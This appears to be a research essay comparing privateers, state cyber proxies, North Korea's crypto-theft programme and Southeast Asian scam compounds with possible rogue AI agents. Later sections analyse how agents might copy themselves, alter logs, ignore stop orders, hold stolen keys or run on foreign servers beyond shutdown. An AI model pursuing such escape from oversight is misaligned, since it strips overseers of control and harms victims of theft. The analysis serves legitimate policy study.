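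The prize court had little power over these men, because traders in Nassau bought their cargoes without asking for a court's judgment. In September 1717 George I of Britain promised a pardon to pirates who surrendered. The following summer Woodes Rogers, a former privateer, arrived with warships to take over Nassau as governor. Hornigold accepted the pardon and hunted other pirates for Rogers. Blackbeard also took a pardon but returned to piracy, and a naval party killed him in November 1718. Rogers hanged eight other men who had gone back to piracy, but attacks continued into the 1720s.

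A century later, American privateers found a different way to carry on after a war, by getting licenses from other governments. When the War of 1812 ended, some captains and investors in Baltimore took commissions from Spanish American colonies that were fighting for independence. They captured Spanish ships from an American port, although the United States was at peace with Spain.

### Why governments gave it up

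In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, a 1994 history of private violence across borders, Janice Thomson asks why states stopped using privateers, mercenaries and armed trading companies. These forces were cheap, and a ruler could share in their profits when they succeeded and disown them when they caused trouble. In Thomson's account, the trouble eventually outweighed the benefits. Raiders attacked neutrals, turned pirate and drew their rulers into quarrels the rulers hadn't chosen. Governments that complained about one another's raiders came to accept that each was responsible for violence its own people committed abroad, and so had to bring them under control. *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of the book, dates the end of this long process to about 1900.

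A simpler explanation is that by the nineteenth century the leading states could afford large professional navies, and their merchants earned more from peaceful trade than from plunder. Britain, with the biggest navy and merchant fleet, had the most to lose from other countries' privateers. This fits the timing of abolition but doesn't explain why states made a treaty instead of letting privateering die out. Thomson is more convincing about the treaty, because a country that gave up its own raiders wanted others to do the same.

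At the end of the Crimean War, Britain, France, Russia and four other powers abolished privateering in the Paris Declaration of 16 April 1856. In return, Britain accepted that enemy goods on neutral ships would generally be safe from capture. The United States, which had a small navy, refused to join. According to the naval historian Michael J. Crawford, it would give up privateers only as part of a wider agreement to protect all private property at sea, and it held that position until the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

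The American Civil War showed that privateers depended heavily on other countries' ports. The Confederacy issued letters of marque in 1861, but Britain and other neutral powers would not let either side bring captured ships into their harbours. The Union navy was blockading the Confederacy's own ports, so the privateers had few places left to sell their captures. Most had given up by the following year, so nobody had to catch them all.

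### Proxies in cyberspace

Modern states also use private attackers, though they seldom admit it. Tim Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, says that more than 30 countries are pursuing offensive cyber capabilities and that they rely on hackers outside their intelligence services. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, a review of Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, says that states use proxies in general partly because they hope to escape international law, hide who was responsible, or act where the public would not support an ordinary military operation.

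Maurer sorts these relationships by how closely the state is involved, and a review in Lawfare explains his terms. Under delegation, the state hands a task to a proxy it effectively controls. Under orchestration, it gives money or practical help to a group that shares its aims. Under sanctioning (unrelated to economic sanctions), it knows about an attacker and does nothing, which in effect helps the attacker. In the terms used for havens, delegation and orchestration are forms of sponsorship, while sanctioning is tolerance, which is mostly how Russia treats its ransomware groups.

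Florian Egloff's *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* covers attackers who, in its publisher's description, have a close relationship with one state and sometimes advance its interests, but are not part of its organisation. They may cooperate and compete with the state at the same time. His doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* (Egloff, 2018), compares three periods of British naval history and finds that those before the eighteenth century match cyberspace best. So the better comparison for a modern hacker is an Elizabethan raider like Francis Drake, whose queen could invest in a voyage and later disown it. The well-documented bonds and courts of the following centuries have few equivalents online.

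i-Soon, a contractor based in Shanghai, shows how such a relationship can work. It sold hacking tools and stolen data to Chinese police and intelligence bodies. In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 of its internal files on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They included contracts, price lists, product manuals and chats in which employees complained about their pay, and they listed targets in India, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere.

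In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. None of them has stood trial, so the details are allegations. According to the department, i-Soon billed between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes it hacked a target at an agency's request. At other times it chose the target itself and then offered the stolen data to buyers, including at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus. It also trained police to hack without its help.

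When i-Soon worked on its own initiative, it behaved much like a privateer. It chose victims based on a general idea of what the state wanted, paid its own costs and earned nothing if nobody bought the results. The agencies could inspect the data before they paid, which gave them some of the power of a prize court, although they had no interest in protecting the victims. They could also easily have the company's staff arrested. There is no sign that i-Soon turned against the Chinese state, but China still failed to keep the work secret. One leak exposed the company's methods and customers, and officials who had dealt with it ended up on an American wanted list.

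As is usual with delegation, the state wants the work done and the damage limited, while the delegate also wants money and knows more about what it is doing. Close supervision helps, but it makes the state's involvement harder to deny. In another article, Maurer argued that if the United States made the consequences of attacks severe enough, other countries would control their proxies more tightly. If it made the consequences only slightly worse, he expected the attackers to become stealthier.

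### Attempts to bring back letters of marque

Some American politicians want to license privateers again, this time against cybercriminals. Three recent bills have gone no further than committee, as far as the public record shows. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which went to the Foreign Affairs Committee. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a matching bill in the House. Lee's bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. By late September, Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, described it as "going nowhere".

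Lee's Senate bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, keeps the licence and the bond. Holders of a letter could attack the computers of foreign groups on a public list and seize their assets, including cryptocurrency. They would have to keep a log of their activities for at least five years, and the government could take up to 15 per cent of what they recovered. But the bill has no prize court, and nobody could sue a holder for anything the letter expressly authorised, so the owner of a wrongly seized account might have little recourse.

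The lack of a court would matter even when the privateer targeted the right person. Money in a scammer's wallet mostly belongs to the scammer's victims, so taking it back is closer to recapturing a friendly ship than to seizing an enemy one. Eighteenth-century statutes set how much the original owner should get back. The bill is meant to help return stolen funds to victims, but it does not set their share or provide a hearing where they could claim it.

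The Trump administration took a more cautious route in August 2026. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups, with written approval for each operation. Officials may require a bond of at least $1 million. A company that finds it has hit an American system by mistake must stop and report it. This is delegation in Maurer's terms, with much tighter control than any privateer accepted.

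The programme may be too restrictive to attract any companies. Hardy sees no apparent financial incentive for them and notes that no court has tested the reading of computer-crime law it relies on. He also complains that it excludes the state-linked attackers who do the most damage. He may be overstating this, because the memorandum excludes only groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. A company like i-Soon, which also hacks for itself, might still qualify as a target. In mid-October the government was choosing the programme's leaders but had not settled how to pay or protect the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

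### Would the same controls work on an AI agent?

No government is publicly known to have licensed a rogue AI agent, so the following is inferred from human privateers. States could control a privateer because they could punish him, he wanted money, he needed a port, and his permission ended with the war. Of these four reasons, the need for a port applies best to an AI agent, and permission ending with the war applies least well.

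A licence is hard to enforce against a holder that can copy itself. Dampier and the St George could each be in only one place at a time, but several copies of an agent could work under one letter, and the state would again struggle to tell which of them had broken the rules. Cryptographic signatures, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack used among themselves, would not identify the copy responsible if every copy had the same key. A log like the one in Lee's bill would help only if the agent could not alter it, and some of those agents had looked into altering logs.

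A surety would work better. If a company put up $1 million for an agent's good behaviour, it would have reason to watch the agent closely and shut down copies that broke the rules. But the company would then be responsible for the agent and would probably operate it, so the agent would no longer be ownerless.

A state would have some leverage over an agent that pays for its own compute, because the agent would need a steady income. That leverage is weaker than it was over privateers, however. A privateer with a shipload of sugar needed a court's approval to sell it openly at a good price, while a hacker with stolen cryptocurrency already has the money, though he may need to launder it. The state would have more leverage if it rewarded the agent with time on government machines, which the agent could not use elsewhere and the government could cut off at once. Any reward would matter less to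 an agent that was still working on some other task and had all the resources it needed.

An AI agent needs a building with chips, power and a network connection, just as a privateer needed a port where it could repair its ship and sell its cargo. If the agent's host state turned against it, other states could try to refuse it refuge, as neutral powers did in 1861 with ships captured by Confederate privateers. But closing one refuge would achieve little if others were open, because an agent with a backup abroad would only need to find suitable machines there, whereas a ship had to sail to its next port.

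The last condition did not hold even for people. After 1713 many privateers carried on without a licence, and after 1815 some obtained new licences. A self-supporting agent would have the same motive to continue, because it would still have running costs after the peace and might have no other trade that paid as well. It might also not accept that the war was over. An agent ordered to keep disrupting an enemy's ports could treat a message to stop as an enemy trick, particularly if its developers had trained it to resist interference.

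A government could set an end date for the arrangement, when the agent's servers would switch off and its passwords would expire. This would work only if the agent had not acquired machines of its own. For agents that had, a pardon might help by offering legal work and permission to keep running. Hornigold accepted a pardon and helped to enforce the peace, but Blackbeard returned to piracy after accepting his, and the navy had to go after him.

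## Could North Korea's cybercrime programme be run with autonomous agents?

The people who steal cryptocurrency for North Korea work for its intelligence service, so the proceeds go to the state. Privateers, by contrast, kept most of what they captured, and Russia's ransomware groups keep most of what they extort. North Korea is therefore the clearest existing case of a government that sponsors online crime, and if any government wanted to run AI agents for profit, it would be an obvious candidate. The human programme is much better documented than any use of agents. Nobody has publicly documented a North Korean operation that agents carried out on their own, so what they might add is a matter of inference.

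Most of the detail comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the team in 2024 after Russia vetoed a resolution on the UN panel of experts that monitored North Korea, Newsday reports. The team used intelligence from its members, public sources and work by companies such as Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the team's report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the subject. But many of the footnotes in the team's report cite only information from a member government, which outsiders cannot check.

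### Who runs the programme and what it earns

Most of North Korea's hackers belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. Two of the bureau's groups, which security companies call TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, grew out of a team it formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had robbed banks. The country also earns money from IT workers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. They work for front companies belonging to several parts of the state, including the ministries for defence and atomic energy and Office 39, which manages money for the leadership.

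The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023, and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later added $400 million for roughly the next three months, bringing the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Theft brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, and arms sales to Russia were another large source.

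The team added up the thefts it could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, valuing the cryptocurrency at its price on the day of each theft. It left out doubtful cases, so the true amount stolen may be higher. It also did not deduct brokers' fees, frozen funds or losses from falling prices, so the government had less to spend than the totals suggest.

A few thefts produced most of the money. The three largest of the 31 thefts the team lists for 2024 made up 70 per cent of that year's total, and the theft from the exchange Bybit made up nearly 90 per cent of the total for January to September 2025. TraderTraitor carried out all four and took about nine-tenths of the value stolen over the whole period. In one passage the team attributes at least $33.5 million to CryptoCore up to May 2025, but the thefts it lists for the group in the same months add up to about $82 million.

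The IT workers earned a further $350 million to $800 million in 2024. In early 2025 the team counted 1,000 to 2,000 of them abroad, mostly in China, and 450 to 1,200 at home. Those abroad earned about $10,000 a month on average, and those at home may have earned much the same. At that rate, the whole workforce would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, and only the upper end of that range reaches the team's lowest estimate for 2024. Either there are more workers than the team counted or they earn more than it thinks. The first is possible because the team calls its count conservative.

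### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency that North Korea stole from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, was in a cold wallet, which is offline except during transfers. Authorised employees had to approve each transfer, which they did through software from another company, Safe{Wallet}, so the hackers attacked Safe{Wallet} first.

Early in February 2025, North Korean hackers, probably posing as recruiters, approached a developer at the company whose software Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, used to approve transfers. They sent the developer a coding test containing hidden malicious code. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, running the test probably gave them control of the developer's computer, and they then entered the company's Amazon cloud account. On 21 February they altered the page on which Bybit's employees approved transfers, so that employees who believed they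 were approving a routine internal payment handed over control of a Bybit wallet. The employees realised something was wrong only after the money had gone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

The FBI (2025) blamed TraderTraitor for the theft, which it put at about $1.5 billion, and asked exchanges to block the stolen funds. By then the thieves had converted some of them into other cryptocurrencies and spread them across thousands of addresses. They probably finished cashing out by September.

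To do this they needed people outside North Korea. After moving stolen money between several currencies, and sometimes through services that mix different customers' funds, North Korean launderers usually convert it into USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. They send the USDT to private brokers, mostly in China, who keep a share and pay the rest in ordinary money into bank accounts that North Korea controls. The Bybit theft was so large that they probably needed more brokers than usual. One broker in Hong Kong had handled more than $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025.

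Another theft failed because the thieves couldn't launder the money. In March 2024 an IT worker hired by Munchables, an online game, stole $62.5 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. The services that could move it quickly to another network accepted no more than 3 ether at a time, and the official route had a 14-day waiting period. He cashed out $6,220. The next day, after talks with the original network's founder, the thieves gave the money back. Chainalysis attributes the failure partly to poor preparation, since the workers involved seem to have understood programming better than laundering.

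### Remote workers and their helpers abroad

A North Korean who applies for a remote job needs an identity that will pass the employer's checks, a computer that appears to be in the right country and an account to receive the wages. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes helpers in several countries who supply these things. Ukrainians provided identities, as well as computers that workers in Laos could control remotely. A collaborator in Argentina maintained more than 20 accounts with the payment company Payoneer, mostly in the names of local people whom she paid, and helped the workers get past security questions. A forger in Pakistan sold the workers passports, driving licences and university diplomas.

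American employers often post a laptop to a new remote employee, so North Koreans posing as American workers need somebody in the United States to receive it. Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona. She kept the laptops running so that the North Koreans could log in from abroad while appearing to work in the United States. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, obtained work at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

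Some workers are good at their jobs. Developers from one team in Laos worked for an American software company for eight years. Another member of that team became a senior leader at an American start-up and subcontracted work to his colleagues. Other workers steal from their employers. In 2024 the monitoring team attributed nine thefts to IT workers, not counting Munchables, worth only about $23 million in total. Since late 2024, workers who have lost their jobs have more often threatened to publish their former employers' data.

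### What North Korean operators use AI for

The public evidence mostly shows AI helping people do these jobs. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that North Korean users, some linked to CryptoCore, had used its tools to debug code and to research hacking tools and cryptocurrency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that TraderTraitor obtained accounts with ChatGPT and, in 2025, with the Chinese service DeepSeek. IT workers use AI-generated faces in their profiles and chatbots to write job applications.

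Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described North Korean workers who relied on the company's Claude models to pass technical interviews and then do their jobs, and who seemed unable to program or write professional English without them. Anthropic sees only how people use its own products, so these workers may not be typical of the workforce. But the report suggests that models can already replace some of the training that North Korea used to have to provide.

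Since then, some operators have apparently begun to run models themselves. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that Kimsuky, a Reconnaissance General Bureau group that spies mainly on officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers, had installed models locally. No outside company could read the group's instructions to these models or close its account. In September 2026 researchers at Genians, a security company, also found traces of an open-source programming agent in PDF files that concealed Kimsuky's malware. The newspaper account is brief, and the traces could mean only that a person used the agent to prepare the files. Local models would also make developers' reports less useful, because the most careful groups would gradually disappear from them.

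None of this shows an agent choosing a victim, breaking in and moving the money by itself. A Chinese group came closer in a 2025 campaign described by Il Foglio. According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the group's tactical work, while people selected the targets. North Korea could presumably copy that approach. In March 2025 Korean media reported that North Korea's intelligence bureau had opened a new centre for hacking research, and one outlet said it would concentrate on AI.

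### What would agents add under state control?

Agents that North Korea ran and could switch off would not be rogue, however much harm they did. They would be the easiest kind for the government to adopt, because they would fit into its existing cybercrime programme.

Autonomous agents would not save North Korea much in wages. An IT worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent of his gross income, or $500 to $1,000 a month if he earns $10,000, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Managers set monthly quotas, and state security officers posted with some teams try to prevent defections. An agent would have to be very cheap to run to compete with these workers on cost alone.

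North Korea has far fewer skilled people than it could use. Workers newly arrived in Laos needed experienced colleagues to train them in programming and English. An agent could start work at once, and the government could run as many as it had chips for. In late 2024, one worker was already operating at least 12 identities across Europe and the United States. If agents did the programming, he might be able to hold several jobs at once, each paying a human engineer's salary.

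But each new identity would need its own documents, bank account and perhaps an address for the laptop. Agents could look for helpers online, as the workers do now, but they would still need somebody to plug the laptop in, and each extra helper is another person the police can arrest. AI could also shrink this part of the business, because companies might stop hiring remote programmers if they could use their own agents. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition between agents will drive pay for online piecework down to subsistence rates, and in that case North Korea's workers would face the same fall in pay.

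Theft has more room to grow. In 2024 CryptoCore contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies, and the monitoring team lists five thefts by the group that year, worth about $71 million. That is roughly one theft for every 240 people contacted, if all five came from those approaches. Agents could write ten times as many messages, in any language and at any hour, but thefts would probably not rise tenfold, because the number of employees with useful access is limited and the industry would learn to recognise the approach.

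An agent as skilled as TraderTraitor would be worth much more than a thousand agents as skilled as an average IT worker. TraderTraitor's largest thefts required weeks or months of preparation and a detailed understanding of how exchanges and their suppliers work together. If agents could do that, the number of skilled hackers would no longer limit the programme. The brokers, who are people with bank accounts, might become the limit instead. The Bybit theft alone strained the usual network.

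### What if North Korea lost control of its agents?

A manager might tell an agent much the same thing he tells his staff, to bring in at least $10,000 every month. This instruction has no end date, like the never-ending tasks Hayum describes, so the agent could decide to rent spare servers and keep money in reserve in case something interrupted its work.

North Korea's few internet links would also give it a practical reason to run agents abroad. Its hackers have already used servers in the Netherlands. North Korean authorities could easily turn off an agent in Pyongyang, but to turn off one on a Dutch server they would need the hosting password or help from the Dutch police, which they would be very unlikely to request.

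The government would probably care most about the money. North Korean hackers often store stolen cryptocurrency in wallets that no company administers, where anyone with the secret key can spend it. An agent that held the only key could keep the money for its own running costs or lose it to another thief. In May 2026, Il Foglio reports, an attacker took about $175,000 by manipulating Bankr, an AI assistant that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on command. A cautious manager would therefore let an agent steal but keep the keys himself. Somebody would then have to approve each payment, which would slow the agent down but keep it dependent on the manager.

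Foreign investigators might not notice that an agent had escaped from TraderTraitor. They attribute attacks partly by recognising tools and methods, and the agent would presumably keep using the group's. North Korea would then be blamed for thefts it had not ordered and no longer profited from. This alone might not worry it much, since it has put up with blame for its own thefts for years.

An attack on China or Russia would be more serious, since North Korea depends on both countries for banking, brokers and places to put its workers. Its human workers have sometimes acted against Chinese interests too. Some IT workers fraudulently obtained work with a Chinese regional hospital network in 2023, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, and in March 2025 China reportedly arrested another IT worker for stealing information about Chinese military technology. The government can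 recall or punish these workers, but it could not do either to an agent running on somebody else's machines. Losing control of an agent would therefore bring North Korea more risk and no obvious benefit.

### Would it take in an ownerless agent?

An ownerless agent from outside would have to offer something North Korea couldn't download or build. It might have access to a foreign bank, or a large store of cryptocurrency. If it were a copy of a leading American company's private model, its weights would probably be worth more to North Korea than any single theft.

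But as in Russia, a host that controlled the machines could copy the weights instead of bargaining for them. Russia lets useful criminals work for themselves, whereas the North Korean units whose place in the state the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team could identify all answer to the party, the army or a ministry. An agent that knew this would have good reason to stay away, and the shortage of chips and internet connections would be another reason.

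North Korea does work with independent criminals abroad. Since at least February 2025, Moonstone Sleet, another North Korean hacking group, has rented ransomware from the Russian-speaking group Qilin, and in 2024 North Korean hackers tried to sell stolen data to another gang, Stormous. An ownerless agent could also trade with North Korean hackers, by selling them access to companies it had broken into or helping to launder their money. Neither side would need to know who or what the other was. The agent would gain a customer but no protection, and it would have to guard against the hackers stealing any cryptocurrency it held.

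### Could an agent copy North Korea's methods?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a rogue AI might not need North Korea, because it could copy the country's methods. The paper imagines someone releasing a capable agent with an instruction such as "survive and spread". It notes that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and argues that a sufficiently advanced system might do the same on a larger scale. The system could copy itself to scattered data centres, use the money for more ambitious projects, and blackmail or manipulate opponents with material from cameras and private messages. The passage offers no evidence for this beyond the comparison with North Korea.

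The comparison works well for theft, because North Korea's hackers do most of it remotely, by writing messages and code under false names. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI can also navigate unfamiliar networks. Blackmail has a precedent too. North Korean IT workers threaten former employers, and Moonstone Sleet demanded 100 bitcoin from an American aerospace company for the return of stolen data.

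An agent would also need much less money than a government with a missile programme. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, an eight-chip machine costs about $210,000 a year. The smallest of CryptoCore's listed thefts in 2024, $1.4 million, would pay for that machine for more than six years, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice a theft of that size.

An agent whose main expense was compute might also be able to do without the brokers, because it could pay any hosting firm that accepted cryptocurrency. North Korea has to turn most of its cryptocurrency into ordinary money to buy what it needs, although its officials have begun to use USDT directly. In 2025 one planned to buy an armoured vehicle with it for nearly $1 million. An agent would still have to disguise where its money came from, because exchanges watch for stolen funds and the company that issues USDT can freeze them.

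Munchables shows how difficult that can be. Moving the stolen ether in batches of 3 would have taken more than 5,800 transfers. Software could automate them, and a well-prepared agent would have known about the limit beforehand. But the victims would still have had time to respond, and automation doesn't help much once they have frozen the money.

North Korea offers no precedent for the most important part of the scenario, an agent that copies itself from one data centre to another. Hackers cannot do that, and Uuk and colleagues found only weak experimental evidence that AI can. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out the protection that North Korea gives its hackers. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok over the attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry ransomware, but he has never stood trial, because foreign police cannot arrest him in North Korea. By contrast, if investigators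 traced an agent to a rented server in an ordinary data centre, the owner could switch it off the same afternoon.

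## Can territory held by militias shelter online operations?

North Korea's hackers are safe because their government wants the money they steal, but online criminals along Myanmar's border with Thailand have lasted for years because the central government has little control there. Militias hold much of the land and lease it to criminal syndicates, most of them Chinese-run. The syndicates' compounds house thousands of workers, many of them held captive, who befriend strangers online and talk them into fake investments.

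The border compounds are the best-documented example of a haven that exists because a state is unable to police it. Any lesson they offer about rogue AI is an inference, because their business needs much simpler equipment than a rogue AI would.

### Who holds the land and collects the rent?

The Karen National Army (KNA), a militia in Myanmar, has its headquarters in Shwe Kokko, a casino town north of Myawaddy. Until March 2024 it called itself the Karen Border Guard Force and had a formal role alongside Myanmar's military. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*, the KNA leases land to criminal groups, sells them energy and guards their compounds. Survivors of KK Park, a compound in the same area, have described guards with KNA insignia on their uniforms.

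The Asset reports that the KNA's holding company also owns 30 per cent of Shwe Kokko's developer, and that a company called Yatai owns the rest. Yatai denies any involvement in crime. Thai police arrested its founder, She Zhijiang, in 2022 at China's request, but the scams in Shwe Kokko continued.

A second militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), has a similar business. Khaosod English's *U.S. Sanctions Thai Company Tied to Myanmar Scam Operations* (2025) reports a US allegation that a DKBA general set up one compound with a Thai company that was a front for Chinese criminal investors.

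Myanmar's government can act in some territory that militias hold. On 27 November 2026, its troops, police and immigration officers raided three compounds in a part of Myawaddy that a KNA faction controls. An eyewitness told Karen News that the raiders took about 150 people to the militia's liaison office (*Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy*, 2026). The raid would have been difficult unless the militia at least tolerated it.

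The government also needs the KNA. Rebels took Myawaddy in April 2024, and the militia played a major part in returning it to military control, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. A government at war has good reason not to attack an ally over its rental income. The haven therefore survives partly because the army is weak and partly because the army tolerates the militia's business in return for its help. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributes.

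Cambodia is a clearer case of tolerance, because its government controls its territory. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans* accuses a sitting senator of controlling compounds and protecting the people who ran scams in them. Private landlords sold protection too. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026), Zhao Hui ran his own compound, leased another from the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and paid protection fees to its chairman, Chen Zhi.

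### Electricity, internet and workers

The compounds on the Myanmar side relied heavily on Thailand, which until February 2025 supplied electricity, internet service and fuel across the border. In Shwe Kokko, where the KNA militia could keep police out but could not generate enough electricity for the town, a company linked to the militia arranged contracts with energy suppliers.

The compounds also need a border that workers can cross. The Standard's *Why online scam operations are flourishing in war-torn Myanmar*, an article by a researcher who has worked along both borders since 2018, compares China's controls with Thailand's. On the Chinese side, police check travellers well before the border, phone users must register SIM cards in their real names, and banks watch transfers abroad closely. Refugees, traders and aid workers have long used the Thai side, and brokers bring trafficked workers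 along the same roads. On a recent trip, the researcher passed three checkpoints on the way to the border town of Mae Sot with only quick document checks. These differences help explain why the compounds cluster near Thailand, and why they can often move when the police arrive.

Many workers answer false job advertisements and then find that they cannot leave. UN Geneva (2026), summarising a report by the UN human rights office, cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people are in scam operations across Southeast Asia. By March 2025, traffickers had brought in victims from 66 countries.

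### How much do the compounds earn?

Most of the large figures for the industry are estimates of what victims lose. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). The article does not explain how the 2025 figure was calculated or whether it covers the same group of victims, so the increase may partly reflect wider coverage.

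Victims also lose more than the compounds earn, because money launderers take a share. UN Geneva cites revenue of more than $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region, which includes Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. If 300,000 people brought that in, each would average about $146,000 a year, or $400 a day. That is plausible for a business that takes some victims' life savings, but high for a workforce that includes many unwilling people.

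The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia's 'Scamdemic'* (2023) cites an earlier UNODC estimate that scams in one unnamed Mekong country may have generated $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion, around half its official GDP. Even if the true amount were a fraction of this, operators could afford to pay officials and commanders much more than their salaries.

### What did the power cut and the raids achieve?

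Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to five border areas in February 2025. The fuel cut mattered because a compound with diesel can run its own generators. The cuts were part of a wider campaign that followed the abduction of a Chinese actor in Thailand that January, and about 5,000 people came out of the Myawaddy compounds. Ahmad (2025) reports in *Thailand's Efforts to Dismantle Scam Compounds Near Myanmar Border Fall Short* that by the end of February a Thai opposition lawmaker was already saying the effort fell short.

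The operations continued, and in October 2025 Myanmar's military stormed KK Park. A spokesman said the army would eradicate online scams "from their roots", but within days local reporters found other compounds in the area working as usual. By late November the military had demolished 217 of the 635 buildings it had identified at KK Park and moved on to Shwe Kokko. In six days there it detained 1,746 foreigners and seized nearly 2,900 computers, more than 21,700 phones and 101 Starlink satellite internet routers. These are the government's own figures, repeated in OpIndia's *Myanmar military blows up online scam centres in Myawaddy* (2025).

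Starlink had given the compounds a way around the Thai internet cut. In October 2025 SpaceX, the American company that runs it, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. But UNODC's July 2026 report found that satellite links still let the compounds operate in remote or closely watched places. Smugglers hid satellite equipment for the compounds in ordinary sea cargo between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*.

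By November 2026, Myanmar's state media claimed that demolition teams had destroyed 90 per cent of Shwe Kokko's six-storey scam buildings and 30 per cent of its five-storey ones, but did not give the number of buildings. Chinese operators were moving about 230 kilometres south to Payathonzu, a border town under the DKBA. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) reports that soldiers and militiamen at three checkpoints on the way collected at least 100,000 baht ($3,000) for each Chinese passenger. Some of the money went to the army, which was also carrying out the demolitions in Shwe Kokko.

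In January 2026 Thai police reported that other gangs from the Myanmar border had built a new compound at Malai, in Cambodia (The Nation's *RTP alleges scammers move bases from Myanmar to Cambodia* (2026)). In June a rights group wrote to Thai police that more than 5,300 people remained trapped at four locations in DKBA territory, according to The Straits Times' *Over 5,300 people trapped in Myanmar scam centres near Thai border*. This is the group's own estimate, but it is larger than the number freed from Myawaddy the year before.

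Under this pressure, operators lost buildings, equipment and many of their workers, and had to pay to move. But a UNODC analyst told reporters in July 2026 that although the compounds "were destroyed", "none of the operations stopped". Many had moved into villas and other smaller properties.

### What happened to the Prince Group?

Governments tried a different approach with the Prince Group, whose business was more exposed to foreign banks and courts. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group and on Chen Zhi, and American prosecutors published an indictment against him. The U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* named 146 targets and accused the group of running at least ten scam compounds in Cambodia. The Treasury also cut off the Huione Group, a separate Cambodian company that laundered criminals' money,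 from the American financial system.

Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, although the United States had publicly indicted him. Chinese authorities formally arrested him in July. The charges include fraud, running illegal casinos and intentional injury, according to Asia Today's *캄보디아 프린스그룹 창업자 천즈 정식 체포*, which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin.

Chen's assets abroad were vulnerable. In May 2026 a Hong Kong court froze more than $1.15 billion linked to him and his associates. CNA's *Woman linked to Cambodia-based scam syndicate Prince Holding Group arrested* (2026) adds that by November Singapore had seized or restricted over S$700 million, roughly $550 million, and arrested a director of several of his companies. But Báo Mới's *Mỹ mở rộng trừng phạt mạng lưới doanh nghiệp* (2026) reports that on 5 November the United States sanctioned another 41 companies and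 other entities for helping the group hide assets and stay in business.

Cambodia also acted at home. By its own count, between July 2025 and October 2026 it took action at 972 suspected sites, charged and detained 5,032 people and sent 23,760 foreigners home. Over the past year it has revoked 18 casino licences linked to the Prince network, according to Báo Mới's *18 sòng bạc liên quan Prince Group bị thu hồi giấy phép*. The scale of the campaign shows that the government could have acted earlier. But the campaign may have made further enforcement harder, because police can find a walled compound more easily than a rented villa. If the operators stay small and scattered, Cambodia could become less able to remove them than it was when it tolerated them more.

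### What can't a militia supply for itself?

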